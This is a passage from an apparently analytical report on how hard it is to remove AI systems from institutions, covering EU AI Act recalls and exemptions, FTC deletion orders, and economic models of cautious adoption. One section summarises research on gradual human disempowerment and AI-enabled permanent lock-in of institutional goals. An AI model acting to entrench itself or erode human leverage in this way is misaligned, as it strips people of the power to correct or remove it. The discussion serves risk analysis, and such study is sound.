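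Abrams and colleagues, who include Milkoreit, reply that the concept is useful if researchers reserve it for changes with three properties: a feedback strong enough to keep the change going, a threshold, and persistence afterwards. Smartphones fail their test because adoption had no sharp threshold, even though each new user made the phones more useful to others and users became locked in.

The feedback also has to be strong. Suppose ten claims move to AI, and assessors lose practice, which leads more claims to move. If every ten claims that move lead to six more, the process stops at a total of 25, but if every ten lead to eleven more, it continues until something else stops it.

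By this standard, nobody has yet shown that AI in institutions has a tipping point. The evidence for feedback comes mostly from models, and the evidence for persistence comes from a few cases in which denial or money often explains the delay. The evidence for a threshold is weakest. AI may turn out to be like smartphones, with real lock-in but no tipping point. If so, a regulator would gain little from searching for one.

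Whether a sector shifts suddenly may depend on how similar its members are. Krueger and colleagues describe a bundle of fibres under a growing load, where each fibre that breaks adds to the strain on the rest. If all the fibres are equally strong, the bundle can snap at once, but if their strengths vary widely, damage builds up gradually, with no single breaking point. A hundred benefits offices with the same vendor, budget rules and caseload would be more like the uniform bundle than a hundred law firms would.

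### How decisions can widen the gap

People can also make a system harder to remove than the technology alone would. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), the political scientist Paul Pierson asked why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had cut social programmes much less than they wanted. Part of the answer is "policy feedback". A programme creates groups who benefit from it and will defend it, whereas the gains from cutting it are spread so thinly that few people notice them.

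In Pierson's account, a pension program's age affected how easily a government could cut it. Britain's earnings-related state pension dated only from 1978, and Thatcher's government cut it heavily in 1986, when few people yet relied on it. The much older American Social Security system proved harder to cut.

An AI system gains supporters in a similar way. They may include its vendor, the consultants who adapt it, a finance ministry that has counted the savings, and applicants who like quick decisions. If removing the system would save five million taxpayers $1 each a year and cost the vendor $5 million, the vendor will hire lobbyists and the taxpayers will probably do nothing.

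Feedback can also turn people against a policy, as Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver argued in *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015). People harmed by Robodebt eventually organised and sued. Whether supporters or opponents prevail probably depends on how soon the people harmed find one another, as English pupils did on results day.

Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. An official who removes an AI system will get the blame for the queue that forms the next week, while one who keeps it can blame its errors on the vendor, a predecessor or the applicants. Removal can therefore look worse to the official even when it is better for the public.

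People also move more slowly when they expect the government to postpone the deadline. Suppose leaving an AI system by a legal deadline costs an office 7 million if it starts now and 9 million if it waits until the last moment, but nothing if it waits and the government postpones the rule. An office that considers only cost will wait if it thinks the chance of postponement is above 22%, because at 22% the expected cost of waiting is 78% of 9 million, or about 7 million.

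The chance of a reprieve may depend on how many offices wait. A government can enforce a deadline against a few stragglers, but it will hesitate to close half the country's benefits offices. If the chance is 10% when most offices comply and 50% when most wait, then waiting has an expected cost of 8.1 million for an office that expects the others to comply, so it complies too, but only 4.5 million for one that expects them to wait, so it waits. The same law therefore has two stable outcomes, and the offices' expectations about each other are enough to produce them.

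Hopes of a reprieve are often reasonable. A 2024 American law required the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok to sell its US business or face a ban in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. Some Pentagon staff delayed replacing Claude because they hoped for a similar reprieve, but they never got one.

### When the body that decides depends on AI

An institution can escape a trap that a lake can't because people can notice the harm, want to end it and have the power to do so. A ministry that uses AI to summarise complaints, draft its options and predict the cost of each may lose some of that ability. If officials also use a faulty system to help judge whether it is faulty, the system influences their decision about whether to remove it.

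Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study how a whole population might stop noticing an error. In their model, many users and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps making new, imperfect measurements. The AI learns from the users' opinions, and the users treat its answer as independent evidence even though it partly repeats what they told it. As a result, they count their own opinions twice.

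If N − 1 users each give the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, and the AI gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, confidence that makes the round trip from AI to users and back is multiplied by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this product is below 1, the echo fades and everyone eventually learns the true value. If it is above 1, confidence in the early estimates grows exponentially while evidence from new measurements accumulates only at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of a false value. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1.

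How easily lock-in occurs depends heavily on how AI training weighs users' opinions, which the model takes as given. If the AI adds up the confidence of all its users, a larger population makes lock-in more likely. If it averages their confidence, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires users to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

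Users can also escape the trap if they reduce their trust enough to bring the product below 1. Because the equations are linear, the old error then fades and users' measurements outweigh it. The threshold is the same in both directions, so recovery is delayed, but there is no hysteresis in the strict sense. If the product were 1.1 for 200 rounds and then fell to 0.9, the accumulated false confidence would take roughly 180 rounds to wear off. However, users who feel increasingly certain have no reason to reduce their trust.

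Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate 100 people who held opinions on topics such as population decline and consulted an AI authority that had read all their views. Over 200 rounds, their opinions converged. But the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, so the result is weak evidence about real people. In records of real conversations with ChatGPT, Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and lastingly after the release of new GPT versions, although it sometimes increased over time. The drops could also have occurred because new versions attracted different users or tasks, and less variety doesn't imply more error.

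In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues focus more on power. They note that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can do the work, people lose that leverage. Competition then favours organisations that hand over more decisions to AI, and the loss spreads, for instance when companies that run largely on AI use their wealth to influence laws. No AI system has to seize power, or even want it, for this to happen. By the time people object, they may no longer have the means to reverse the process.

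Pensioners are an awkward case for this argument. They no longer work, yet they do well in many democracies because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these states still need everyone else's work. Oil states are a better comparison, since their governments can fund themselves from oil revenue instead of taxing citizens' work. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a government that stops needing its citizens' labour may still answer to them if strong institutions are already in place.

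Another objection is that people could ask AI systems to warn them and help them organise, provided the systems do what their users want. This would help people notice the problem, but it wouldn't remove the penalty for moving first, which the students who chose green too early also faced. A company that kept people in charge while its rivals didn't could still lose business. A treaty or a law could change that, but only while governments still respond to voters. Nobody has measured how much human participation a government needs to stay responsive, so the point of no return is a conjecture, and the decline might be gradual and reversible for a long time.

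*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI able to do everything people can do would let an institution preserve its goals for millions of years or more. Human institutions change because their members die, disagree and reinterpret the rules, whereas AI systems could be copied exactly, checked against backups and repaired. The institution could consult a copy of the original AI on how to apply its goals in new situations. If it also had overwhelming economic and military power, no rival could displace it.

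An institution with a one in 10,000 chance of failing each year has an even chance of lasting about 7,000 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk must be below about one in 1.4 million. Copying can reduce some risks this much. If each of five copies has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, and differences are settled by majority vote, a majority will be corrupted at only about one in 100,000 checks. This assumes the copies fail independently, but a flaw in the original design would be present in all five.

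Finnveden and colleagues claim that such a lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. It would require people to give AI systems stable goals, and one institution or alliance to gain a dominance that no government has ever had. Their argument also does not establish which goals would last, since the same methods could preserve one ruler's wishes or a constitution that later generations could amend by vote.

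## What can regulators order undone, and how do existing rules treat systems already in use?

Regulators in Europe and the United States can already order some AI systems to be taken out of use. But their governments have also exempted many existing systems from new rules, and postponed or repealed other rules.

### Bans and recalls under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions at work. The bans bind both the provider, which develops or sells a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Both must stop as soon as a ban applies, even if no regulator has ordered them to.

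*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, a little over four months after publication. A provider can keep selling a general image generator that has adequate safeguards against such images, so the bans don't always require removing a system.

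For other systems, an authority has to act first. The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the procedure. When a national market surveillance authority (a body that checks products on sale) has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates the system. If it finds a breach, it must order the company or office responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company or office doesn't comply, the authority itself restricts or bans the system. That measure stands unless another country's authority or the Commission objects within three months, or within 30 days if the case involves a banned practice.

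Under the Act's definitions, withdrawal stops a system from reaching new customers, while recall takes it out of service where people already use it. A benefits office could therefore keep using an entrenched system after its withdrawal.

A recall could be very disruptive. The hypothetical agency has 40 caseworkers left to do the work of 100, and its recruits need six months before they can decide cases alone. Even if it hired 60 replacements on the day it lost its AI system, it would fall behind by more than three and a half months' worth of cases. The AI Act doesn't oblige anyone to keep the service running in the meantime. The authority could order a correction instead, and probably would if one were possible. But if the system has to be removed, the authority can't openly give the agency six months under Article 79. It can only give the agency more time by taking longer over its evaluation,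 which has no deadline.

The Article 79 procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but most of the requirements that authorities would enforce through it do not apply yet. Those requirements cover "high-risk" systems. They start in December 2027 for AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding benefit claims, and in August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Until then, authorities can use the procedure mainly against banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules.

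From those dates, providers will also have to act without waiting for an order. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers. A deployer that thinks a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority. So the benefits office may have to switch off its system if it suspects a risk, even if no authority has ordered it to.

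The Commission's AI Office, not a national authority, polices both the systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models and the systems inside very large online platforms. It has the same powers as a national authority, and can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply. But when a national authority asks it to step in, it has up to four months to say whether it will. For the general-purpose models themselves, the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with no fixed deadline. Recalling a model could break thousands of applications that depend on it, as happened on a smaller scale when the applications Kim studied lost their models.

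### Deletion orders in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has no AI-specific law to enforce, so it relies on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the FTC's deletion remedy dates to 2019, when the agency required the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete personal data and any algorithms derived from that data.

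Everalbum used customers' photos from its photo app, Ever, to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, announced in 2021, gave the company 30 days to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and 90 days to delete any model or algorithm it had developed with customers' facial data. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement. The order contains no provision for keeping a service running, and probably didn't need one, because Everalbum had closed the app in 2020 and said it had already released a new face recognition model that used none of the app's data.

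The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and the FTC accused it of ignoring the risk that the system would misidentify customers. In February 2024, a court approved a settlement that barred the chain from using such systems for five years. According to the FTC, Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and direct other companies to do the same. But the company said it had stopped using the software more than three years earlier, Biometric Update's *Rite Aid's proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years* reported.

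Neither order removed a system that anyone still depended on. The orders punished past conduct and stopped the companies from profiting from it, but they don't show what would happen if the FTC ordered an agency or a hospital to delete a model it used every day.

Deletion has since gone out of favour. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that such remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match that did not require them to delete data.

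The FTC has also cancelled one of its own orders. In 2024 it barred Rytr, the maker of an AI writing assistant, from offering a tool that could write fake customer reviews. *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* (Ensor and Feldman, 2026) reports that the agency set the order aside on 22 December 2025 as an undue burden on AI innovation. The vote was unanimous, and the FTC denied that it was retreating from AI enforcement in general, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Walks Back Its Rytr Enforcement Action*. The Rytr order had lasted about a year, compared with the 20-year term of the Everalbum order. A company that receives such an order now has some reason to wait for a change of government before dismantling anything.

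### Data-protection orders, and whether companies obey

European data-protection authorities can act faster than either. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets them limit or ban a company's use of personal data, temporarily or permanently, and decide how quickly the company must comply. Italy's orders against ChatGPT and, in January 2025, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek took effect immediately. As with the other powers, nobody has to keep the service available for people who rely on it.

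An authority can sometimes stop part of what a company does and leave the service running. In August 2024 Ireland's regulator went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok. X agreed within days to suspend that use, and Grok stayed online. This disrupts users much less than a ban would, but it doesn't reduce their dependence on the system.

A short deadline doesn't guarantee compliance, particularly when a company has no office or assets within the regulator's reach. In October 2022 the French data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, €20 million and gave it two months to stop collecting facial images of people in France and delete those it had. By the following spring the authority had still received no proof of compliance, so it imposed a further €5.2 million penalty. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined Clearview €30.5 million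 and said it was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, because earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct.

The public record is too incomplete to establish how often regulators order AI systems withdrawn, or how often companies actually withdraw them. The FTC ordered the deletion of algorithms in at least six cases between 2019 and early 2024, including cases over the Weight Watchers diet app for children and Amazon's Ring cameras. All except the Cambridge Analytica case were settlements, which suggests that most of the companies that settled complied, but outsiders rarely see the sworn statements to the FTC that would confirm it. The AI Act's recall powers were only four months old in December 2026. The AI Office will have to publish its decisions and name the companies, so Europe may eventually have a better count than the United States,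 at least for the systems the office supervises.

A useful record would also include whether the system was still in use when the order arrived. The Rite Aid ban and an order to a welfare agency still using its system to process cases would each count as one withdrawal, but only the second would provide evidence of exit costs, because Rite Aid had already stopped using its system.

### Who is spared, and until when

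Most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply to systems already in use when those requirements take effect. *Article 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), as amended by the Digital Omnibus, contains the exemptions.

| System | Exempt if on the market or in use before | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 | no date, unless its design changes significantly |
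| High-risk, in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | no date, unless its design changes significantly |
| High-risk, intended for public authorities | the same two dates | 2 August 2030 |
| Part of the EU's large databases, such as those for visas and asylum | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Generators of text, images or sound (duty to mark the output as artificial) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

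None of these exemptions covers the banned practices. Read literally, the one for high-risk systems exempts them from the rest of the Act, so an authority that wanted to recall an old, unchanged credit-scoring system would presumably have to use another law, such as data protection law.

The Digital Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 for sensitive uses, and by one year, to August 2028, for regulated products. The cutoff for the exemption moved too, so a private company that installs a hiring system between August 2026 and December 2027 may never have to comply. The compliance deadline for public authorities didn't move, so their grace period shrank from four years to two years and eight months.

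The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, which gave lawmakers a practical reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

The argument for a lasting exemption is that changing or leaving a system can be expensive. Suppose a vendor would have to spend 2 million to make an old product comply, but expects only 1.5 million in further profit from its ten customers. It would drop the product. If changing suppliers cost each customer 3.4 million, as it does the hypothetical agency, they would spend 34 million in total to replace a product that could have been made compliant for 2 million. An authority that had to check every old product would also spend time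 on harmless ones, leaving less for the dangerous ones.

But the exemption doesn't follow exit costs very closely. Lawmakers explained in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus that once a provider has lawfully sold a single unit of a high-risk system, it can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A bank that first buys the product in 2031 has no exit cost to protect, since it hasn't adopted anything yet. And public authorities, which probably find it at least as hard as companies to change systems in a hurry, have a final date when private users have none. (There is a good reason to be stricter with them, because people can't take their benefit claim to a competitor, but that is an argument about harm rather than exit costs.)

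On the other reading, the clause rewards early installation. If making a product comply costs 2 million and rushing it out before December 2027 costs an extra 0.5 million, the vendor saves 1.5 million by rushing and will probably spend less time on testing. A rival that starts selling a week after the cutoff pays the full 2 million and has to charge more.

The exemption can also discourage repairs. If correcting a fault in an exempt system counts as a significant change of design, the vendor pays 2 million for compliance on top of the cost of the correction, so it will leave some faults it would otherwise have fixed. The rule then adds to the cost of getting out of a bad state, much as an exit cost does in Dixit's model.

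How long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. Verint replaces the model behind its chat service roughly every 12 months, and providers keep retiring old models, so few systems built on language models will stay the same for ten years. If a new model counts as a significant change, most of these exemptions will end within a few years. If it doesn't, a system could have every part it had in 2027 replaced and still be exempt. Older kinds of software that nobody needs to update, such as a simple scoring formula, could stay exempt for decades either way.

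Each reading seems right about part of the clause. Exit costs justify exempting customers who already had the system, at least for a time, but not customers who adopt it later. Exempting those later customers will increase the number of entrenched deployments that regulators eventually have to deal with.

### Is a repealed rule harder to restore than it was to repeal?

The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements to December 2027, when they will take effect without another vote unless lawmakers stop them. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act asks too much of companies, therefore calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and complains that the EU only bought time. Those who want strict rules might find the automatic start reassuring. However, if the missing standards are late again, lawmakers will have the same reason to postpone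 a second time. The Omnibus entered into force six days before the original deadline, so companies that had ignored the deadline did better than those that had prepared for it, and more companies may wait next time.

California had the opposite default. In 2020 it banned face recognition in police body cameras for three years. A bill to extend the ban failed in 2022, the ban lapsed on 1 January 2023, and an attempt to revive it also failed. Because the ban expired automatically, its supporters needed a new majority to keep it.

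Presidents can easily issue and revoke executive orders. President Biden's order of October 2023 required, among other things, that developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. Three days later he told federal agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy, as DiResta (2026) describes in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. A later president could quickly reissue the order, but rebuilding the agencies' work would take much longer because it depends on staff who may have left.

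A repeal can leave some of the old practice in place. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the Biden-era guidance on how agencies use AI, but it still told them to stop using high-impact systems that lacked certain minimum safeguards.

Restrictions on police use of face recognition are the best set of cases, because more than a dozen American cities and several states adopted them between 2019 and 2021, and some soon reversed that decision.

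| Place | Restriction began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | October 2020 | In 2021 the state allowed searches in child sexual abuse cases |
| New Orleans | December 2020 | In July 2022 the city allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes |
| Virginia (local police) | July 2021 | In July 2022 the state allowed a list of uses, with accuracy requirements |

New Orleans is close to a test of hysteresis in rules. The council banned the technology in a year of protests against the police and relaxed the ban when murders were rising. Murders then fell by more than half between 2022 and 2024. If the rule had depended on crime alone, the ban should have returned. But by the end of 2025 neither New Orleans nor Virginia had restored its original ban, as one would expect if the threshold for restoring a rule is higher than the threshold for keeping it.

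It is weak evidence, though, because other conditions changed too. The protests had ended and the software had become more accurate, so a city that had never banned it might also have declined to ban it in 2025. The police were also using the technology much more than in 2020. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the New Orleans police had for two years received live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras, which the 2022 rules did not allow. A council that restored the ban would now be taking away something officers used every day.

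The clearest case of a restored rule comes from outside AI. In 2015 the US communications regulator adopted "net neutrality" rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It repealed them in 2017 and restored them in April 2024. That June, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, which had helped both the original rules and their repeal survive in court. No longer required to defer, an appeals court struck down the restored rules in January 2025. Repeal took less than a year from proposal to vote, while restoration took more than six years and then failed because of this legal change, not because internet providers had adapted to operating without the rules.

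Governments have also tightened some rules. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk requirements, also added bans on abusive images. In 2024 Detroit's police, who had arrested an innocent man after a false match, agreed in a settlement not to arrest anyone based on face recognition alone. Both changes followed obvious harm that was hard to defend, and neither restored a repealed rule.

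Most of the rules that governments withdrew or weakened were very new. Virginia's ban lasted a year, New Orleans's lasted 19 months and Biden's order lasted 15 months. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and postponed it in August 2025, before it took effect. Pierson likewise found that newer pension programmes were easier to cut. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule have some interest in keeping it, because new competitors must also obey it. Companies have no such reason to keep a rule that hasn't taken effect.

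AI rules are all fairly young, so the pattern could be a coincidence. San Francisco's 2019 ban on face recognition is one of the oldest, and it stayed in force after a March 2024 vote loosened the city's other limits on police surveillance. But the Washington Post found that the city's police had got around the ban at least five times by asking other forces to run the searches.

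## How should rules be written if leaving costs more than entering?

The AI Act exempts many existing systems partly because removing them is expensive. A regulator who expects that expense can also act earlier, before an office depends on the system, but few people then know whether it will do harm. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control, but by the time people know its effects, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

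*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that Collingridge's answer was to prefer technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. He favoured small units, low fixed costs and keeping several options open, even though this gives up economies of scale. He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Electricity planners build for growth in demand, consumers get used to plentiful power, and demand grows as expected. Something similar could happen to a benefits office. If AI lets it answer claims within minutes, people may send more claims than its old staff could have handled, so rehiring that staff would no longer be enough. Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them influence over decisions.

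The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is real but less disabling than it sounds, because new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Robodebt fits this description, because simple arithmetic was enough to show that averaging would produce wrong debts. The article's harder cases include risks that depend on how people respond to a technology and risks from technologies with vaguely defined uses. The dilemma should therefore matter less for a system that performs one fixed calculation than for a general-purpose model that staff use in ways nobody planned.

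### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when a decision is irreversible, ordinary calculations leave out the value of keeping the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call this option value.

Suppose an AI system earns an office 1 in the first period. In the second, it brings 6 with probability 0.7, or proves harmful with probability 0.3, and then the office must remove it at an exit cost of E. Suppose also that waiting would reveal the harm equally well, perhaps because testers can find the fault in a laboratory. The two choices are worth:

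- adopt now: 1 + 0.7 × 6 − 0.3E = 5.2 − 0.3E
- wait: 0.7 × 6 = 4.2

Adopting now is right only if 1 exceeds 0.3E, so the exit cost E must be below about 3.3. An office that asked only whether the system was better than nothing would adopt it at any exit cost up to 17.3. For exit costs between those figures, adopting now is better than never adopting but worse than waiting. The 6 doesn't affect the timing, because if the system is good, the office gets it whether it adopts now or waits.

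If the hypothetical agency adopted a harmful system, it would lose the 6.3 million spent on adoption and also have to pay to exit. Exiting after one year would cost up to 9 million, because more of the contract would still be unpaid. The agency could therefore lose about 15.3 million, compared with a first-year saving of 2.6 million. If waiting a year would show whether the system is harmful, the agency should adopt immediately only if the chance of harm is below about 17%. Counting harm to claimants would lower that threshold.

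Waiting doesn't help if only use reveals the harm, because the office learns nothing and faces the same gamble one period later. A limited trial is better. If the office tries the system on a tenth of its work, it earns 0.1, and ending the trial costs a tenth of E. The trial is worth 4.3 − 0.03E if it always reveals the harm, but 4.3 − 0.165E if it has only an even chance of doing so, because half of the harmful systems then go on to full adoption.

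| Exit cost E | Adopt everywhere now | Wait, harm comes to light anyway | Wait, nothing learned | Trial that reveals the harm | Trial with an even chance of revealing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 20 | −0.8 | 4.2 | 0 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

At an exit cost of 10, a good trial is worth almost as much as waiting for free information, while waiting without learning anything is worse than adopting everywhere. A trial that reliably reveals the harm is better than adopting everywhere once the exit cost, E, exceeds 3.3. If the trial has an even chance of revealing the harm, E has to exceed 6.7.

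Even a large trial will miss some harms if it is too short. Three months may be enough to find wrong decisions, but not to find skills that fade over years. A trial with a tenth of the staff also shows little about the cost of leaving at full scale, because the other nine-tenths still do the work by hand and can take back the rest.

### What economists' models recommend

Larger models of the same trade-off reach different conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the harm.

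In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some of the sectors using it can't switch back. They assume that society learns about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. The best course in their model is to adopt slowly at first and speed up as time passes without a disaster. In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case half the sectors using it would be stuck with it. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because they assume that a more powerful technology does more damage.

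Those figures also depend heavily on the assumption that a danger takes 20 years on average to become apparent. If the average is five years, the same equations give full adoption after about 21 years. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain such values are.

Acemoglu and Lensman's proposed tax on using the technology may be more useful to a regulator than their timetable. The tax is proportional to the probability that a sector will be unable to stop using the technology. With the values of the 40-year example, a sector whose failure would cost outsiders as much as the sector produces would start by paying about 36% of its output. If it halved that probability, it would pay about 18%. The tax would give companies a reason to make sure they can stop using the technology. Where the government can't set a separate rate for each sector, they suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from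 using the technology until a set date.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that only use reveals harm. The chance of discovering it equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. If adoption is reversible, this is a reason to adopt faster. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and may do damage of 3, and that the future counts almost as much as the present. A planner who couldn't learn anything would adopt AI only if the chance of damage were below one third. One who can learn and withdraw should adopt it at any chance up to one half. (The 2024 manuscript has a sign error in this condition, so these figures come from solving the model again.)

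If adoption is irreversible, Gans's planner often starts with partial adoption. In the same example, the best starting level is 58% when the chance of damage is 30%. At a 35% chance, a planner who couldn't learn would not adopt AI at all, but one who can learn starts at 46%. These shares are large because the planner in this model learns little from a small trial.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) allow small trials to reveal much more. They also explain that a tax on harm may not work, because a developer who thinks harm unlikely expects to pay little tax and releases the product anyway. The regulator can't fix this by charging optimists more, because every developer would then pretend to be a pessimist. They recommend that the regulator either allow release or require a limited trial, and then use the results to approve the product or withdraw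 it. Their main model assumes that withdrawal is possible, which it may not be once a system is entrenched. A regulator who follows their advice should therefore keep the trial small enough that the product can still be withdrawn.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning and assumes that nobody can ever scale the technology back. It recommends a cap on how far the technology may spread by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. This cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the developer knows or how much risk the developer is willing to take. In the model, a developer that stays below the cap is waiting to see whether bad news arrives, and its caution also benefits everyone else.

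Among rules with that guarantee, the cap is also the only one a regulator would never have reason to replace halfway through. This helps when offices ignore deadlines because they expect a postponement. But the proof does not account for political pressure, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the cap, who should decide and how to enforce it.

Adopting AI slowly can make sense even when there is nothing to learn by waiting. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models an economy with a limited capacity to absorb the people AI displaces. Some slower pace is better than instant adoption if the adjustment costs it avoids outweigh the gains it postpones.

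Most of these models support starting small when leaving is hard, but they give no common figure for how small or how long. For each kind of system, a regulator has to judge whether the likely harms would show up in a laboratory, in a small trial or only in wide use.

### Which measure changes which quantity

Several measures could make an exit easier, but they affect different parts of the problem.

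| Measure | What it changes | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Staged adoption | How dependent the office is when harm appears | The cost of software it has already bought |
| Expiry date on permission to use AI | Who has to act for use to continue | The exit cost |
| Several suppliers | The cost of supplier substitution | The cost of returning to human work |
| Funded exit plan | How soon an exit can start, and who pays | The shortage of trained people |
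| Regular practice without AI | How far skill falls | The number of staff |
| Retained human staff | The cost and speed of returning to human work | The yearly saving from AI |

**Staged adoption.** If the hypothetical agency gave AI only a fifth of its claims in the first year, 12 caseworkers would leave instead of 60, and removing the system would cost about 0.6 million in hiring and training instead of 2.9 million. But the agency would still have to buy nearly all the software, sign the five-year contract, and pay the other 48 caseworkers 2.9 million that year. With a 30% chance of removal, the expected saving on hiring and training is only 0.7 million. Staging would mainly benefit the claimants whose claims a faulty system would otherwise have handled. The agency would do better to stage the contract too. A one-year contract would avoid 3.5 million in wasted fees if the system failed,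 so at a 30% chance of failure it would be worth paying up to about 1 million extra for one.

**Expiry dates.** The EU approves pesticides for limited periods, so their makers have to apply for renewal. The approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022. The European Commission extended it by a year because the safety review was late, and then renewed it for ten. If offices expect permission to use an AI system to be renewed in the same way, they will let their staff go as though it were permanent, and when it expires the regulator will face offices that can't work without the system. Regulators therefore need to combine an expiry date with a second measure that keeps exit possible. For example, they might require an office to show before each renewal that its staff can still decide a sample of claims by hand.

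**Several suppliers and exit plans.** The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires an exit strategy for any outside computing service that supports a critical function. The firm must identify alternatives, write a transition plan and test it. Its contract must also oblige the supplier to keep the service running during an adequate transition period. A benefits office would lack this kind of protection if an authority recalled its system under the AI Act. But a bank can comply by planning to move to another supplier or run the software itself, so the plan need not include anyone who could do the task without a computer.

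An exit plan also needs money. American nuclear operators must provide for the cost of dismantling their plants long before the plants close. If the hypothetical agency saved up its 7 million exit cost over the five-year contract, it would set aside 1.4 million a year, more than half of what AI saves it. It would keep the money if it never left. Requiring agencies to save this way would also show officials the exit cost when they decide whether to adopt AI, a cost they might otherwise leave to their successors.

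**Regular practice.** In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged but did not require airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because constant use of autopilots could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. Three years later the transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA had no adequate way of checking whether pilots kept those skills.

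What assessors practise also matters, since the Boeing 747 pilots had kept their hand-flying skills better than their navigation skills. By analogy, assessors should practise deciding whole claims, including finding the relevant facts, and not only checking the AI's drafts. Half a day of this a week for the agency's 40 remaining caseworkers would cost about 0.24 million a year in staff time. Lambiotte expects measures that only slow skill loss to leave the recovery threshold unchanged, so practice has to be frequent enough to keep skill above some minimum indefinitely.

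### The price of keeping people

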